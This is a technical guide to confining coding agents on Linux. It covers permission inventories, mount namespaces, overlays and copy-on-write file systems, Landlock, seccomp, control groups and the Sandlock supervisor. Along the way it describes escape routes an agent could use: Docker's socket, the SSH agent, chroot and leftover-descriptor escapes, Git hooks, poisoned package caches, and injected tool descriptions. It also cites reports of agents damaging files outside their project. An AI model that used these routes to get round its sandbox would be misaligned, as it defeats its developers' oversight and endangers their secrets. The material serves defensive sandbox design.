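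Servers also issue identifiers, or handles, for things like an open browser window or a shopping cart, and no list call covers these. The standard advises servers that know who is calling to check the caller's authorization each time, because "a handle is a name, not a capability". If the server doesn't know who is calling, anyone with the identifier can use it, so the server should make it hard to guess and let it expire.

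### Why a listing is not a boundary

Unix keeps listing and access apart in its directory permissions. As GNU's *Structure of File Mode Bits* explains, read permission on a directory lets a user list its contents, while execute permission lets the user access the files inside. Suppose root owns two directories on the example host. Other accounts have only execute permission on `/srv/specs` and only read permission on `/srv/fixtures`. Each directory contains one file that everyone may read. Agent A, running as `dev`, would see this:

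```
$ ls /srv/specs
ls: cannot open directory '/srv/specs': Permission denied
$ cat /srv/specs/login.json
{"max_attempts": 5}
$ ls /srv/fixtures
users.json
$ cat /srv/fixtures/users.json
cat: /srv/fixtures/users.json: Permission denied
```

This follows from how the kernel resolves a path, as described in the Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)*. For `/srv/specs/login.json`, the kernel starts at the root directory and looks up `srv`, then `specs`, then `login.json`. At each directory along the way it checks for execute permission, which the manual calls search permission. It never checks for read permission on a directory, because it isn't listing anything. It then checks the file's own permissions, which allow reading. In `/srv/fixtures`, A can read the list of names, but the kernel refuses to look any of them up. This surprises even experienced users. In *x bit for dirs*, a discussion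 on the Linux kernel mailing list, one participant posted a transcript in which `ls` fails on a read-only directory, and another ran the commands and found that `ls` works.

An unlisted file is therefore safe only while nobody knows its name. Hood (2001), in *x bit for dirs*, objected to execute-only directories because a user can "list" them by trial and error. The error messages help, since a wrong guess returns "No such file or directory", while a correct guess at a file that A may not read returns "Permission denied". A language model can also guess names better than most attackers could in 2001, because it was trained on a great many projects, where secrets tend to be in files called `.env` or `credentials.json`. It may not have to guess if the name appears in a README or an old log.

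The same gap exists in harnesses, where removing a tool from the list given to the model restricts the agent only if no other tool does the same job. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists 599 outcomes that matter for security, such as deleting a file outside the workspace or reading a credentials file, and reports which of them three coding agents could bring about in each of their modes. OpenCode's Plan mode restricts the file-editing tool but keeps the shell, and the agent could still bring about exactly the same 537 outcomes as in the ordinary Build mode. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the shell, and the number fell from 552 in the default mode to 76. These figures depend on which outcomes were listed, and they count what is possible, not what an agent is likely to do, but these limitations don't easily explain the difference between the two Plan modes.

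In the paper's results for Codex, Full Access mode can bring about 599 of the outcomes and the more cautious modes 597. However, 279 of the 597 require approval from the user or from a second model acting as reviewer, while none of the 599 do. The inventory should therefore list an outcome as reachable only if the agent can bring it about without anyone's approval, and note where approval would open a further route.

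### Reach through other programs

Agent A cannot open root's files directly, but it can use Docker, which runs as root, to start a container with the host's entire disk attached. From inside the container, A can read or change any file on the machine. Similarly, A could use the SSH key agent to sign a login request and get into other machines, even if the developer made the key file unreadable.

To find such routes, the developer can treat the host as a graph. Let D(p) be the resources that program p can use directly, and let S(p) be the programs that act on requests or data from p. What p can reach is then at most

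R(p) = D(p) ∪ ⋃ R(q), taken over all q in S(p).

Starting with A, the developer lists every socket, port and tool server that A can use, along with the account that the program behind each one runs under and what that account can open. The developer then does the same for the services those programs call, and repeats this until nothing new turns up. The result is an upper bound on what A can reach, because a careful service refuses some requests. For example, the issue tracker's server might be able to delete its whole database but give callers no way to trigger the deletion. A service that is less careful about what callers can make it do is a potential confused deputy.

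Agent B also belongs in S(A), since B installs packages from a cache that A can write to. Today this adds nothing to what A can reach, because both agents have all of `dev`'s authority. Once they have separate accounts, the shared cache would be one of the main ways for A to reach B's repository.

### The inventory of agent A

Suppose A's current task is to fix the login module, and its tests read both `login.json` and `users.json`. The listings and the graph give the following inventory.

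| Resource | Needed | Listed | Reachable | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/srv/a/repo` | read, write | yes | read, write | read, write |
| `/srv/b/repo` | no | yes | read, write | no |
| `/var/cache/pkg` | read, add | yes | read, add, replace | read, add |
| `/srv/specs/login.json` | read | no | read | read |
| `/srv/fixtures/users.json` | read | yes | only through Docker | read |
| `/home/dev/.ssh` | no | yes | read, write | no |
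| SSH key agent | no | yes | log in elsewhere as the developer | no |
| `DEPLOY_TOKEN` | no | yes | publish the website | no |
| B's processes | no | yes | stop, read environment | no |
| Root's other files | no | partly | through Docker | no |
| `search_issues` | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| `delete_issue` | no | yes | yes | no |
| `export_users` | no | yes | no, server refuses A | no |
| Public package index | download | no | yes | download |
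| Rest of the internet | no | no | yes | no |

The developer has to *remove* any access A has that the rules don't permit. This applies to most of the table, including A's ability to replace packages in the cache. Credentials have to be kept out of A's environment altogether. Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), explains that credentials that never enter a sandbox cannot leak from it, whether because of a user, an attacker or the model itself.

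`users.json` calls for *granting*, because A needs the file and the rules permit it, but A can't read it by the ordinary route. The developer should fix the directory's permissions promptly, because an agent that can reach Docker has a reason to use it to get a file it needs but can't read directly. For `login.json`, the developer only needs to mention the path in A's instructions.

The developer can *hide* `export_users`, because A cannot use it and its description only takes up space in the prompt. Access to a tool has to be removed before the tool is hidden, though. If the developer only dropped `delete_issue` from the list that the model sees, A's shell could still send the server the same `tools/call` request with A's credentials, and the next inventory would look cleaner even though A's access had not changed.

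An agent can also have access it doesn't need, such as write access left over from yesterday's task. For this reason, *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) counts the options shown to the model as part of the system's security state. A later section covers grants that end with the step that required them.

### Evidence for the developer, text for the model

When an agent is a learned model, the developer uses the listing as evidence of what the agent can reach, and the model reads it as text and plans from it.

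The developer should collect the listing from outside the agent, using the kernel and the servers' configuration. Asking A what it can access produces a plausible answer based on whatever is in its prompt. Even running `ls` through A's shell is risky after an injection, because A can replace the `ls` command that the shell runs.

An agent reads a listing as text, and that text affects what it does next. In MCP, the model chooses a tool using only the request and each tool's name, description and schema, as *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) points out. Whoever writes a description can therefore influence the choice, and may hide instructions in the description. Directory names can also carry messages, as a later section shows.

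Long lists also make models worse at choosing tools. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) reports that the descriptions of 120 networking tools took up more than 166,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) with some Qwen models. One of those models needed over 100 seconds to produce a tool call. As the lists grew, the share of cases in which the model called no tool rose from 8% to 19%.

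If a short list omits the right tool, the model can't choose it and may not detect that anything is missing. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) compared a fixed shortlist of five tools with one whose length varied by request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1% of the time with the variable list and 87.1% with the fixed one. But on hard requests, where the search system ranked the right tool between 6th and 20th, the variable list included it only 16.7% of the time, and the fixed list never did.

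With files, an incomplete view could do more damage. If B's library is missing from A's view, A gets "No such file or directory" when it looks for the code behind a failing test. It might reasonably conclude that the library was never written, and write a new one. If A had gotten "Permission denied" instead, it would at least have known that something was there.

The company Cursor had a related problem with its sandboxed coding agents. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) describes agents that kept repeating the same blocked command, even though the shell tool's description already explained the sandbox. The agents recovered much better once the error messages also named the restriction that caused the failure and, in some cases, suggested asking for more access. Haugland gives no figures for the improvement, but the account is convincing, because an agent that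 sees only a failed command can't tell whether a sandbox rule or a typing error caused the failure.

Ke would go further and build each agent's view around what is relevant to its task as well as what it may access. A debugging agent would see logs and failing tests, while a planning agent would see deadlines and owners. The idea is attractive, but Ke doesn't offer a mechanism for it. Somebody would have to predict what is relevant, and the login bug might be in a file they didn't think to include.

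The developer can tell agent A that its access is limited without revealing what is in the places it can't reach. The shell tool's description might read: "You can use `/srv/a/repo`, `/srv/specs/login.json` and the package cache. Other projects exist on this machine and you cannot open them. If a fix belongs in one of them, stop and report it." This gives the model no forbidden file names to try and no secrets to repeat. It also makes A less likely to write its own version of B's library because it couldn't find the original.

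## Building each agent's file view with a mount table

Most of the access that the developer has to take away from agent A goes through files or sockets that appear as files. A *mount table* determines which of these exist for A. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of the 207 that described real harm or a working attack, 42% involved harm outside the project, to system files, the user's other files or secrets. People mostly report spectacular failures, so this isn't a rate for ordinary use, but it suggests that a good file view would prevent a large share of the damage, though not the damage inside the project.

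### Mounting and private tables

To *mount* a file system is to attach its tree of files to an existing directory. After the developer mounts a USB disk at `/mnt/usb`, the path `/mnt/usb/notes.txt` leads to a file on that disk. A *bind mount* makes a file or directory that is already visible appear at a second path.

Each *mount namespace* has its own mount table, so processes in different namespaces can open the same path and get different files. If no mount in A's table makes `/home/dev/.ssh` reachable, the kernel returns "No such file or directory", as it would if the directory didn't exist. The key's file permissions don't matter in that case, so a careless `chmod` on the host can't expose it to A.

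The idea comes from Plan 9, an operating system from Bell Labs. *The Use of Name Spaces in Plan 9* (Pike, Presotto and colleagues, 1992) describes how each process can assemble its own tree of names. Its `mount` call attaches the files of a service to a directory, and `bind` makes part of the existing tree visible in a second place. A new process either shares its parent's name space or gets a copy that it can change independently. Plan 9 has no global name space, but it follows conventions such as keeping programs in `/bin`. On a machine with MIPS processors, for example, it binds `/mips/bin` to that path.

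Plan 9 also presents network connections, running processes and windows as files, so leaving `/net` out of a name space removes the usual route to the network. A Linux mount table controls only files, while separate namespaces control the network and the list of processes. Pike and his co-authors mainly wanted to combine resources from several machines, whereas the developer of the example host wants to leave most resources out.

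### Building the view step by step

The developer needs a *launcher*, a small program that runs as root, builds A's view and then starts the harness under the account `agent-a`. The commands below omit the steps that create empty directories and the usual links from `/bin` and `/lib` into `/usr`.

```
# 1. new mount and process namespaces
unshare --mount --pid --fork bash
# 2. private propagation
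mount --make-rprivate /
# 3. an empty root and read-only system directories
mount -t tmpfs tmpfs /run/view-a
mount --bind /usr /run/view-a/usr
mount -o remount,bind,ro /run/view-a/usr
# 4. the workspace
mount --bind /srv/a/repo /run/view-a/srv/a/repo
# 5. fresh /tmp and /proc
mount -t tmpfs tmpfs /run/view-a/tmp
mount -t proc proc /run/view-a/proc
# 6. change of root
cd /run/view-a
pivot_root . oldroot
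cd /
# 7. removal of the old root
umount -l /oldroot
rmdir /oldroot
```

A new namespace starts with a copy of the host's table, so step 1 alone hides nothing. Step 2 deals with *propagation*, which copies mounts and unmounts from one namespace to another. Linux developers added it so that a newly inserted disk, for example, could appear in every namespace at once. The Linux man-pages' *mount_namespaces(7)* explains that systemd, the program that starts most Linux systems, turns propagation on for every mount. The `unshare` command has turned it off in new namespaces since version 2.27 of its package, but a launcher that makes the system call directly must turn it off itself.

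Step 3 creates a `tmpfs`, a temporary file system in memory, and adds only the directories A needs. In step 6, `pivot_root` makes this the root and moves the old one to `/oldroot`, from which step 7 removes it. Leaving out a step has these effects:

| Missing step | Effect |
|---|---|
| New namespace | The launcher changes the host's own table, and `pivot_root` moves the host's other processes to A's view. |
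| Private propagation | A's mounts can appear on the host, and the host's new mounts can appear in A's view. `pivot_root` refuses to run if the mounts involved are shared. |
| Read-only system directories | Only file permissions stop A from replacing `git` or the compiler for everyone on the host. |
| Workspace | A has no project to work on. |
| Fresh `/tmp` | If the launcher binds the host's `/tmp` instead, A sees other programs' temporary files and sockets, often including the SSH key agent's. |
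| Fresh `/proc` | If the launcher binds the host's `/proc` instead, A sees B's processes and may get back to the host's files through their `root` links. |
| Change of root | A still starts from the host's root, and the new view is just another directory. |
| Removal of the old root | A can read the host's files under `/oldroot`, as far as its account's permissions allow. |

The `cd /` in step 6 is easy to forget. According to the Linux man-pages' *pivot_root(2)*, the call does not change the caller's current directory unless that directory was the old root. If the launcher had started in `/home/dev` and skipped both `cd` commands, the harness could still open `.ssh/id_ed25519` by its relative path, even after step 7.

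### Why `chroot` is weaker

The older call `chroot` changes only the directory where a process's absolute paths begin, so the host's mounts stay in the namespace. In one of the manual's examples, a mount still exists after `chroot /mnt`, but it can't be reached by path and `/proc/self/mountinfo` no longer lists it. A listing taken from inside can therefore omit the host's mounts, just as it would after `pivot_root`.

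A process that keeps root privileges can escape a `chroot` by changing its root directory to a subdirectory while its current directory stays outside that subdirectory, then moving up through `..`. An unprivileged process needs something more, such as an open descriptor for a directory outside the `chroot`. After `pivot_root` and the unmount, the old root is no longer in the mount table, but a process can still reach it through a descriptor that was left open.

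Linux launchers can now build a mount table without copying the host's. Brauner (2026), in *[GIT PULL 00/12 for v7.0] v7.0*, introduced `nullfs`, an empty, unchangeable file system that sits beneath all other mounts. The next version's *[GIT PULL 11/12 for v7.1] vfs mount* added flags that create a namespace containing only `nullfs`. A launcher can open the directories it wants to share, enter the empty namespace and attach them one by one. If it omits a directory that a tool needs, the tool fails, which is much easier to notice than a directory shared by mistake.

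Agent A may also be able to create namespaces, since many systems let any user run `unshare --user --map-root-user --mount` and become the administrator of a nested one. Linux locks the mounts that such a namespace inherits, so A can't remove one to see what it covers or make a read-only one writable. *Commit 7c8a4671*, in Linux 7.1, relaxed this lock to let a process remove an inherited mount after placing another beneath it. The new mount takes over the lock, so the covered files stay hidden. A kernel flaw can still let A bypass any namespace.

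### Reading one line of the table

Once the harness runs, its workspace might appear in `/proc/self/mountinfo` like this:

```
412 405 259:2 /srv/a/repo /srv/a/repo rw,nosuid,nodev - ext4 /dev/nvme0n1p2 rw
```

The Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_mountinfo(5)* defines eleven fields, one of which is empty here.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `412` | Number of this mount |
| 2 | `405` | Number of its parent, here the mount at `/` |
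| 3 | `259:2` | Device number of the file system |
| 4 | `/srv/a/repo` | Directory within that file system that A sees |
| 5 | `/srv/a/repo` | Path where it appears, counted from A's root |
| 6 | `rw,nosuid,nodev` | Options for this mount only |
| 7 | (none) | Propagation tags, such as `shared:5` |
| 8 | `-` | End of the optional fields |
| 9 | `ext4` | Type of file system |
| 10 | `/dev/nvme0n1p2` | Source, here a disk partition |
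| 11 | `rw` | Options for the whole file system |

`nosuid` stops programs in the mount from switching to their owner's account when they start, and `nodev` disables device files. Field 6 is the one to check for A's restrictions, but it is easy to confuse with field 11. The line for A's `/usr` would have `ro` in field 6 because A can't write through this mount, and `rw` in field 11 because the host can still write to the same disk.

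### Agent A's complete table

The following table gives A what the inventory marked as needed. All lines also carry `nosuid`, and all except `/dev` carry `nodev`.

| A's path | Source | Access | Reason | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/` | new `tmpfs` | read | Holds only the other mount points and a few links | Its own |
| `/usr` | host's `/usr` | read | Git, Python, compilers and the harness | Same |
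| `/etc` | `/srv/agent-etc` | read | A few prepared settings, without passwords or keys | Same |
| `/dev` | new `tmpfs` | read, write | `null`, `zero` and `urandom`, but no disks | Its own |
| `/proc` | new `proc` | read, write | Shows only A's processes | Its own |
| `/tmp` | new `tmpfs` with a size limit | read, write | Scratch space and A's home directory | Its own |
| `/srv/a/repo` | same path on host | read, write | The task | `/srv/b/repo` instead |
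| `/srv/specs/login.json` | same file on host | read | The login tests read it | Absent |
| `/srv/fixtures/users.json` | same file on host | read | The login tests read it | Absent |
| `/var/cache/pkg` | same path on host | read | Packages that A installs | Same |

No mount option lets A add packages to the cache without also letting it replace them, so A's cache is read-only and a separate service has to add new packages. This is less convenient, but it prevents A from planting a package for B.

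The line for `users.json` lets A read the file even though A can't enter its directory on the host, `/srv/fixtures`. When A opens the file, the kernel follows the path through directories the launcher created and never checks the host directory. However, a mount of a single file stays attached to that file rather than to its name. If the developer's editor saves a change by writing a new file and renaming it over the old one, A will keep reading the old version until the launcher builds a new view.

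A can no longer reach the SSH key, B's repository or Docker's socket by path. It can still read `DEPLOY_TOKEN`, which it inherits in its environment. The developer can also add path rules after mounting, as described in the next section.

### Checking the table with `listmount` and `statmount`

A launcher can check the mounts it created by reading `mountinfo`, but the format is awkward for programs. LWN, a Linux news site, counted 34 lines in the file on its editor's basic desktop machine, few of them for actual disks. The kernel may also reuse a mount's number for a later mount, so a program can examine the wrong one. *Linux 6.8 Introduces New Syscalls For More Detailed File-System Mount Information* (Larabel, 2024) reports that two system calls added in Linux 6.8 avoid both problems.

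`listmount` returns the new 64-bit IDs of the mounts under a given parent. If the list is too long for one call, the calling program continues from the last ID it received. `statmount` takes one of these IDs and the fields to return, such as the source directory, options or propagation. The Linux man-pages' *statmount(2)* warns that the kernel may leave out some requested fields, so the program has to check which ones it got. For A's table, the program would compare each mount with the ten planned lines and would not start the harness if it found an extra mount.

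According to the manual, both calls require the privilege flag `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, so the launcher should make them rather than A. Since Linux 6.18, `statmount` can examine a child namespace from outside through a file descriptor for `/proc/<pid>/ns/mnt`.

### Faults to check for

The launcher should check field 6 of every line to find writable host directories. A recursive bind mount also brings in the mounts below the top one, and making the top mount read-only leaves the others writable. Even the intended writable directory is a risk if programs on the host later run files from it. A could add a Git hook, a script that Git runs automatically, and it would run with `dev`'s authority at the developer's next commit. Zhong and colleagues collected reports in which some agents similarly used files inside the project to change the security settings of the user's editor.

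An agent's file view must leave out control sockets such as `/run/docker.sock`. Mounting one read-only doesn't stop the agent from using it, because sending a request through a socket doesn't count as writing to the file system. Some local sockets have no path and belong to the network namespace, so the mount table doesn't affect them.

Symbolic links are mostly harmless inside the view. If a file in A's repository links to `/home/dev/.ssh/id_ed25519`, the kernel looks for that path in A's own tree and finds nothing. But a program outside the view, such as the developer's backup software, could follow the link to the real key. A harness's file tool could do the same if it runs outside the view, so the shell and the file tool should both run inside. The launcher is also at risk, because it runs as root. If it creates a mount point in a directory A can write to, A could put a link there before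 the next start and redirect the mount.

Propagation tags in field 7 show that a mount is still connected to another namespace. `shared` means that changes go both ways and `master` means that A only receives them; A's table needs neither tag.

File descriptors that the launcher opened before the change of root still work afterwards. If one refers to a host directory, agent A could use it to open the files beneath that directory without an absolute path. The launcher should close every descriptor the harness doesn't need and check `/proc/<pid>/fd` for any left open. Since Linux 7.0, it can also pass a descriptor to `statmount`, which returns no mount point if the descriptor belongs to a mount that the launcher has already removed.

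Mounting an empty file over a secret is a less reliable way to hide it than leaving it out of the agent's view. Suppose the launcher covers `/srv/a/repo/.env` this way for A. The developer might still replace `.env` on the host by saving a new version. Linux then removes the covering mount from A's namespace, so A can read the new file. The developer should keep such files outside the repository.

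### What the table tells the agent

A can read its own `mountinfo`, where some lines contain details about the host. Field 4 gives the source directory, fields 3 and 10 identify the disk, and field 11 may contain further paths. If the developer had mounted `/home/dev/clients/acme-merger/repo` at `/srv/a/repo`, A could learn the client's name and the nature of the job, even if it couldn't open anything else in `/home/dev/clients`.

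This would hardly matter for an ordinary program, but a learned agent may copy the path into a commit message or use it to plan its next attempt. Giving source directories neutral names, such as `/srv/work/17`, avoids most of this problem. The table also makes it fairly obvious to A that it's in a sandbox, so the developer shouldn't rely on hiding that.

### Views that keep changes separate

So far A writes directly to the developer's repository, so the planted signing key from the tampered test would still get through. An *overlay* gives the developer a chance to look first. It combines a read-only lower directory with a writable upper one and shows A a single merged tree:

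1. When A reads an unchanged file, it gets the original from the lower directory.
2. When A first writes to a file, the kernel copies the file to the upper directory and changes the copy.
3. When A deletes a file, the kernel puts a marker called a *whiteout* in the upper directory, and the file disappears from A's view.

The general name for this is *copy-on-write*. With `/srv/a/repo` as the lower directory, the upper directory contains everything A changed. The developer can compare the two, then copy the changes into the lower directory or delete them. In the example, the new signing key would show up as a change to a file the developer hadn't expected A to touch.

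Git offers something similar, and coding harnesses often give each agent a separate *worktree*, a second checkout of the project. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) argues that a worktree duplicates every file whether or not the agent will change it, and that it suits text better than large binary files. Zhong and colleagues add that Git doesn't capture ignored files or anything outside the repository. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary directory, which the agent can delete.

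Linux's own implementation, OverlayFS, has weaknesses too. Renaming a large file copies all of it. A single upper directory doesn't show which command made which change. Adding a new layer after each command would show this, but *TClone* (2026) found that every added layer slowed reads of unchanged files. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, OverlayFS failed at about 50 snapshots because the list of layers became too long for the mount command.

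### File systems made for agents

YoloFS, which Zhong and colleagues built, keeps one current view and records its history separately. A task runs like this:

1. The agent runs a command inside a mount namespace with YoloFS as its root, so it has no other path to the files.
2. YoloFS holds back every change. Opening a file for writing creates a copy, while renaming only records the new path.
3. After the command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and tells the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted.
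4. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, in case going back was the mistake.
5. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and accepts or discards them. The agent can't do either.

YoloFS also has rules for paths, because reading a secret can't be undone. A command that tries to access a path marked `ask` has to wait until the user allows or denies that particular access.

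The researchers tested this on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4.6 let the damage happen in ten and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In one of these, a compiled "lint" program, which should only check code for errors, deleted two files, and the agent found this unusual enough to undo. In the other three projects, it accepted the damage as part of the job, as when a deployment script deleted the source directory. The user could still have rejected those changes.

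This is good evidence that agents benefit from seeing what a command did, but eight out of 11 is probably too optimistic for real projects. The test projects had 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was hard to overlook. An attacker would also choose a change that fits the task, like the planted signing key, and this is the kind of change the agent accepted. Protection against these changes depends on how carefully the user reads the final list.

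On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. YoloFS reduced the average number of times the user was interrupted from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. OpenAI's Codex, using its ordinary sandbox, also averaged 0.4 interruptions and completed every task. YoloFS therefore interrupts the user less than constant approval prompts do, but no less than a sandbox that lets the agent write freely in its project. Its advantage over such a sandbox is that the user can undo what the agent did in the project.

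The kernel part of YoloFS recognises an agent by its root directory and rejects attempts from that root to accept changes or edit rules. Its protection therefore depends on the mount table. If A could reach Docker's socket, it could start a process with a different root, and YoloFS might treat that process as the user's.

Other systems from 2026 use copy-on-write to let agents try several solutions at once. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) presents BranchFS, which creates a separate view for each attempt in under 350 microseconds and doesn't need root access. BranchFS keeps the first attempt to be accepted and invalidates the others. This suits five attempts at one bug, but not A and B if they shared a repository, because the developer wants to keep the work of both. Zhong and colleagues found that using BranchFS added more than two minutes to a 20-second build, though they built a competing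 system.

*DeltaBox* (2026) restores the memory of running processes along with their files, because a process whose memory still refers to files from an abandoned attempt may fail or overwrite something. Similarly, if the harness restores the files but not the model's list of messages, the messages will still describe code that no longer exists, so the harness should tell the model what was undone.

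### Lending a workspace to another agent

Sometimes an agent needs help from another agent that can't see its files. *AWCP* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that lets one agent lend a directory to an agent on another machine for a limited time. The lender sends an invitation that describes the task, the directory, the duration and whether the borrower may write. The borrower can accept on narrower terms, such as read-only access for a shorter time. The lender then sends the connection details, and access ends when the borrower finishes or the time runs out.

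The borrower can work on a live mount of the directory or on a copy. With a copy, the lender can apply the results immediately, hold them for approval or ignore them. With a live mount, every change takes effect at once and AWCP overrides any request for approval. In one demonstration, a text-only agent lent a folder of over 100 mixed images and damaged files to an agent that could see pictures. The borrower used a live mount to delete the damaged files and sort the rest. This worked, but a wrong deletion would have taken effect immediately too, so a copy with approval is safer for anything without a backup.

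Nie and colleagues leave permissions for individual files to future work, so the developer would have to lend the smallest useful directory, such as `/srv/a/repo/tests`. A lending service that runs inside agent A's view can lend only what A can already reach. If the service ran on the host as `dev` instead, A could ask it to lend `/home/dev/.ssh`, and only the service's own admission rules could prevent that.

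## Limiting system calls, paths and resource use

Agent A now has its own account and mount table, so it can't open the SSH key or B's repository. But a mount table only determines which files exist for A. A test that A runs can still use up the machine's memory, start processes until B's tests stall, or send A's source code to any server on the internet. It can also make system calls that no test needs, and a flaw in the kernel code that handles one of them could give it control of the host. Inside the repository, A can write to every file, including the Git hooks that later run with `dev`'s authority.

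Linux has separate mechanisms for limiting paths, system calls and resource use. Landlock restricts access to files, network ports and other processes. Seccomp filters block system calls, and control groups cap memory, processor time and the number of processes.

### Landlock

Landlock lets a process give up access that its account would otherwise have. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, the feature's manual, describes the goal as restricting "ambient rights", which is the kind of authority that let A read the SSH key in the first place. The launcher would use it like this:

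1. It creates a ruleset that names the kinds of access to control, such as reading files, writing files or connecting over TCP. Landlock will deny all of these unless a rule allows them.
2. It adds rules. A file rule consists of an open descriptor for a directory and the kinds of access to allow beneath it.
3. It sets `no_new_privs`, which stops programs such as `sudo` from gaining extra privileges when they start.
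4. It applies the ruleset to itself with `landlock_restrict_self` and then starts the harness.

A process can restrict itself without root. Once it has, neither it nor its children can lift the restriction, but they can add more rulesets. The kernel allows an access only if every ruleset and the ordinary file permissions allow it. Agent A could therefore start its test process with an extra ruleset that makes the repository read-only, which gives Linux programs a simple form of attenuation.

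Landlock also restricts some actions that a mount table doesn't. It can stop A from sending signals to processes outside its sandbox and from connecting to local sockets that have no path. A sandboxed process also can't use the debugging call `ptrace` on a process outside its sandbox. The latest version in Salaün's manual can deny the use of new namespaces and Linux privilege flags, which prevents A from making itself the administrator of a nested namespace.

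Landlock still can't control several calls that act on files, including `stat`, `chmod` and `chown`. If the developer relied on Landlock alone and left A running as `dev`, A couldn't read the SSH key, but it could look up the key's size and date or change its permissions. Landlock also doesn't restrict files that a process opened before it applied the ruleset.

Landlock also handles exceptions inside an allowed directory poorly. A ruleset allows an access if any rule along the file's path allows it, so once one rule makes `/srv/a/repo` writable, no other rule in the same ruleset can make `/srv/a/repo/.git/hooks` read-only. A second ruleset could allow writing only in selected subdirectories, but then agent A could not create files at the top of its repository. Mounting the hooks directory read-only works better. Landlock's network rules specify ports but not hosts, so a rule that allows port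 443 allows connections to nearly every website.

Each Landlock version adds new kinds of rules, and Salaün advises programs to apply whatever the running kernel supports. This makes sense for a document viewer that has to run on many machines. A launcher for agents should instead refuse to start if a protection is missing, because the developer would otherwise rely on rules that the kernel never applied.

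### Seccomp filters

A *seccomp filter* is a small program that the kernel runs whenever a process makes a system call. The filter receives the call's number and arguments, and it can allow the call, return an error or kill the process. Child processes inherit the filter and can't remove it. Agent A's tests don't need to mount file systems, load kernel modules or trace other processes, so a filter can block the system calls that do these things. Agent A then can't exploit any flaws in the kernel code that handles those calls.

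When a program opens a file, it passes the kernel the memory address of the path. A seccomp filter receives that address but can't read the path stored there, as the Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* explains. The filter can therefore block every attempt to open a file, but it can't allow `login.json` and refuse `id_ed25519`.

The same limitation affects `clone3`, a newer call for creating processes. Its options are in memory too, so a filter can't distinguish a program starting an ordinary thread from one creating a new user namespace. Sandboxes often make `clone3` return the error for a nonexistent call, so that the C library falls back on the older `clone`, whose options the filter can inspect.

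### Control groups

A *control group* is a set of processes that share a limit on resources. The launcher creates the group, writes its limits to files under `/sys/fs/cgroup` and puts the harness in it. Every process the harness starts joins the same group. Three of these limits matter most for A:

- `memory.max` caps the group's total memory. If the group exceeds it and the kernel can't free enough, the kernel kills a process in the group.
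- `cpu.max` caps processor time. The value `400000 100000` allows 400 milliseconds of processor time in every 100 milliseconds, which is the equivalent of four cores.
- `pids.max` caps the number of processes and threads. Once A reaches it, attempts to start another one fail.

The kernel may kill the harness instead of the test that used up the memory. To prevent this, the launcher can create a group for commands inside A's group and give it a lower memory limit. Files in A's `/tmp` also count toward the memory limit, because that file system is in memory.

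Control groups only limit how much of a resource a program uses, regardless of whether it is compiling code or mining cryptocurrency. They don't cap disk space, so A could still fill the disk with log files in its repository. The developer needs a file system quota to prevent that.

### How Sandlock divides the decisions

Some useful rules for an agent don't fit any of these mechanisms. The developer may want A to connect only to the package index, or to have network access while installing packages but not while running tests. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents an open-source sandbox for such cases, which needs neither root nor control groups.

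Sandlock sorts rules by when the answer becomes known. If it can settle a rule before the program starts, it turns the rule into a Landlock rule or part of a seccomp filter, and the kernel enforces it alone. If the answer depends on a value that exists only at run time, the seccomp filter pauses the call and notifies a *supervisor*, an ordinary process outside the sandbox. If neither can enforce a rule reliably, Sandlock denies the operation. For agent A, the division might look like this:

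| Rule | Answer known | Decided by |
|---|---|---|
| Write only in `/srv/a/repo` and `/tmp` | Before the start | Landlock |
| Never mount a file system | Before the start | Seccomp filter |
| Connect to port 443 on any host | Before the start | Landlock |
| Connect only to the package index | When A connects | Supervisor |
| Download from the index but don't upload | When A sends the request | Local proxy |
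| Keep changes in a separate copy for review | At each file operation | Supervisor |

The supervisor looks up each allowed hostname once, at the start, and accepts only the addresses it found, so an attacker can't bypass the rule by later pointing the name at a different address. This also rules out rules like "any subdomain of example.com", because the supervisor needs specific hostnames to look up. The proxy can read encrypted requests only if the developer installs Sandlock's own certificate in the sandbox.

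The program that starts the sandbox can also register a function that Sandlock calls at certain events. The function might, for example, cut off the network from the moment A starts its first test after a package install. Wang and Zheng caution that a program's name and arguments are only a signal. A function that blocks `curl` by name won't stop a copy of `curl` called `report`, so the file and network rules still have to enforce the restriction.

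### The race between checking and using

Checking an argument from outside is harder than it looks. Suppose A runs a downloaded program that may connect only to the package index. The program has two threads, which share the same memory:

1. Thread 1 stores the index's address in memory and calls `connect()` with a pointer to it.
2. The kernel pauses the call. The supervisor reads the address and approves it.
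3. Thread 2 overwrites the address with that of the attacker's server.
4. The kernel resumes the call, reads the address again and connects to the attacker's server.

Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* race. Because of this race, the manual for the notification mechanism warns strongly against using it to implement a security policy. According to the manual, a supervisor may let a call continue only if something else would still block a dangerous version of the call.

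Sandlock avoids the race by making the connection on the program's behalf:

1. The supervisor obtains a duplicate of the program's socket with the system call `pidfd_getfd`.
2. It copies the address into its own memory and checks that the paused call still exists. Without this check, it could read the wrong program's memory if the original had exited and a new process had received its number.
3. It compares its copy of the address with the allowed ones.
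4. It connects the socket using its own copy and sends the result back to the program. The kernel never carries out the original call.

Thread 2 can still change the address, but nothing will read it again. Both descriptors refer to the same socket, so the program can use the connection as if it had connected the socket itself.

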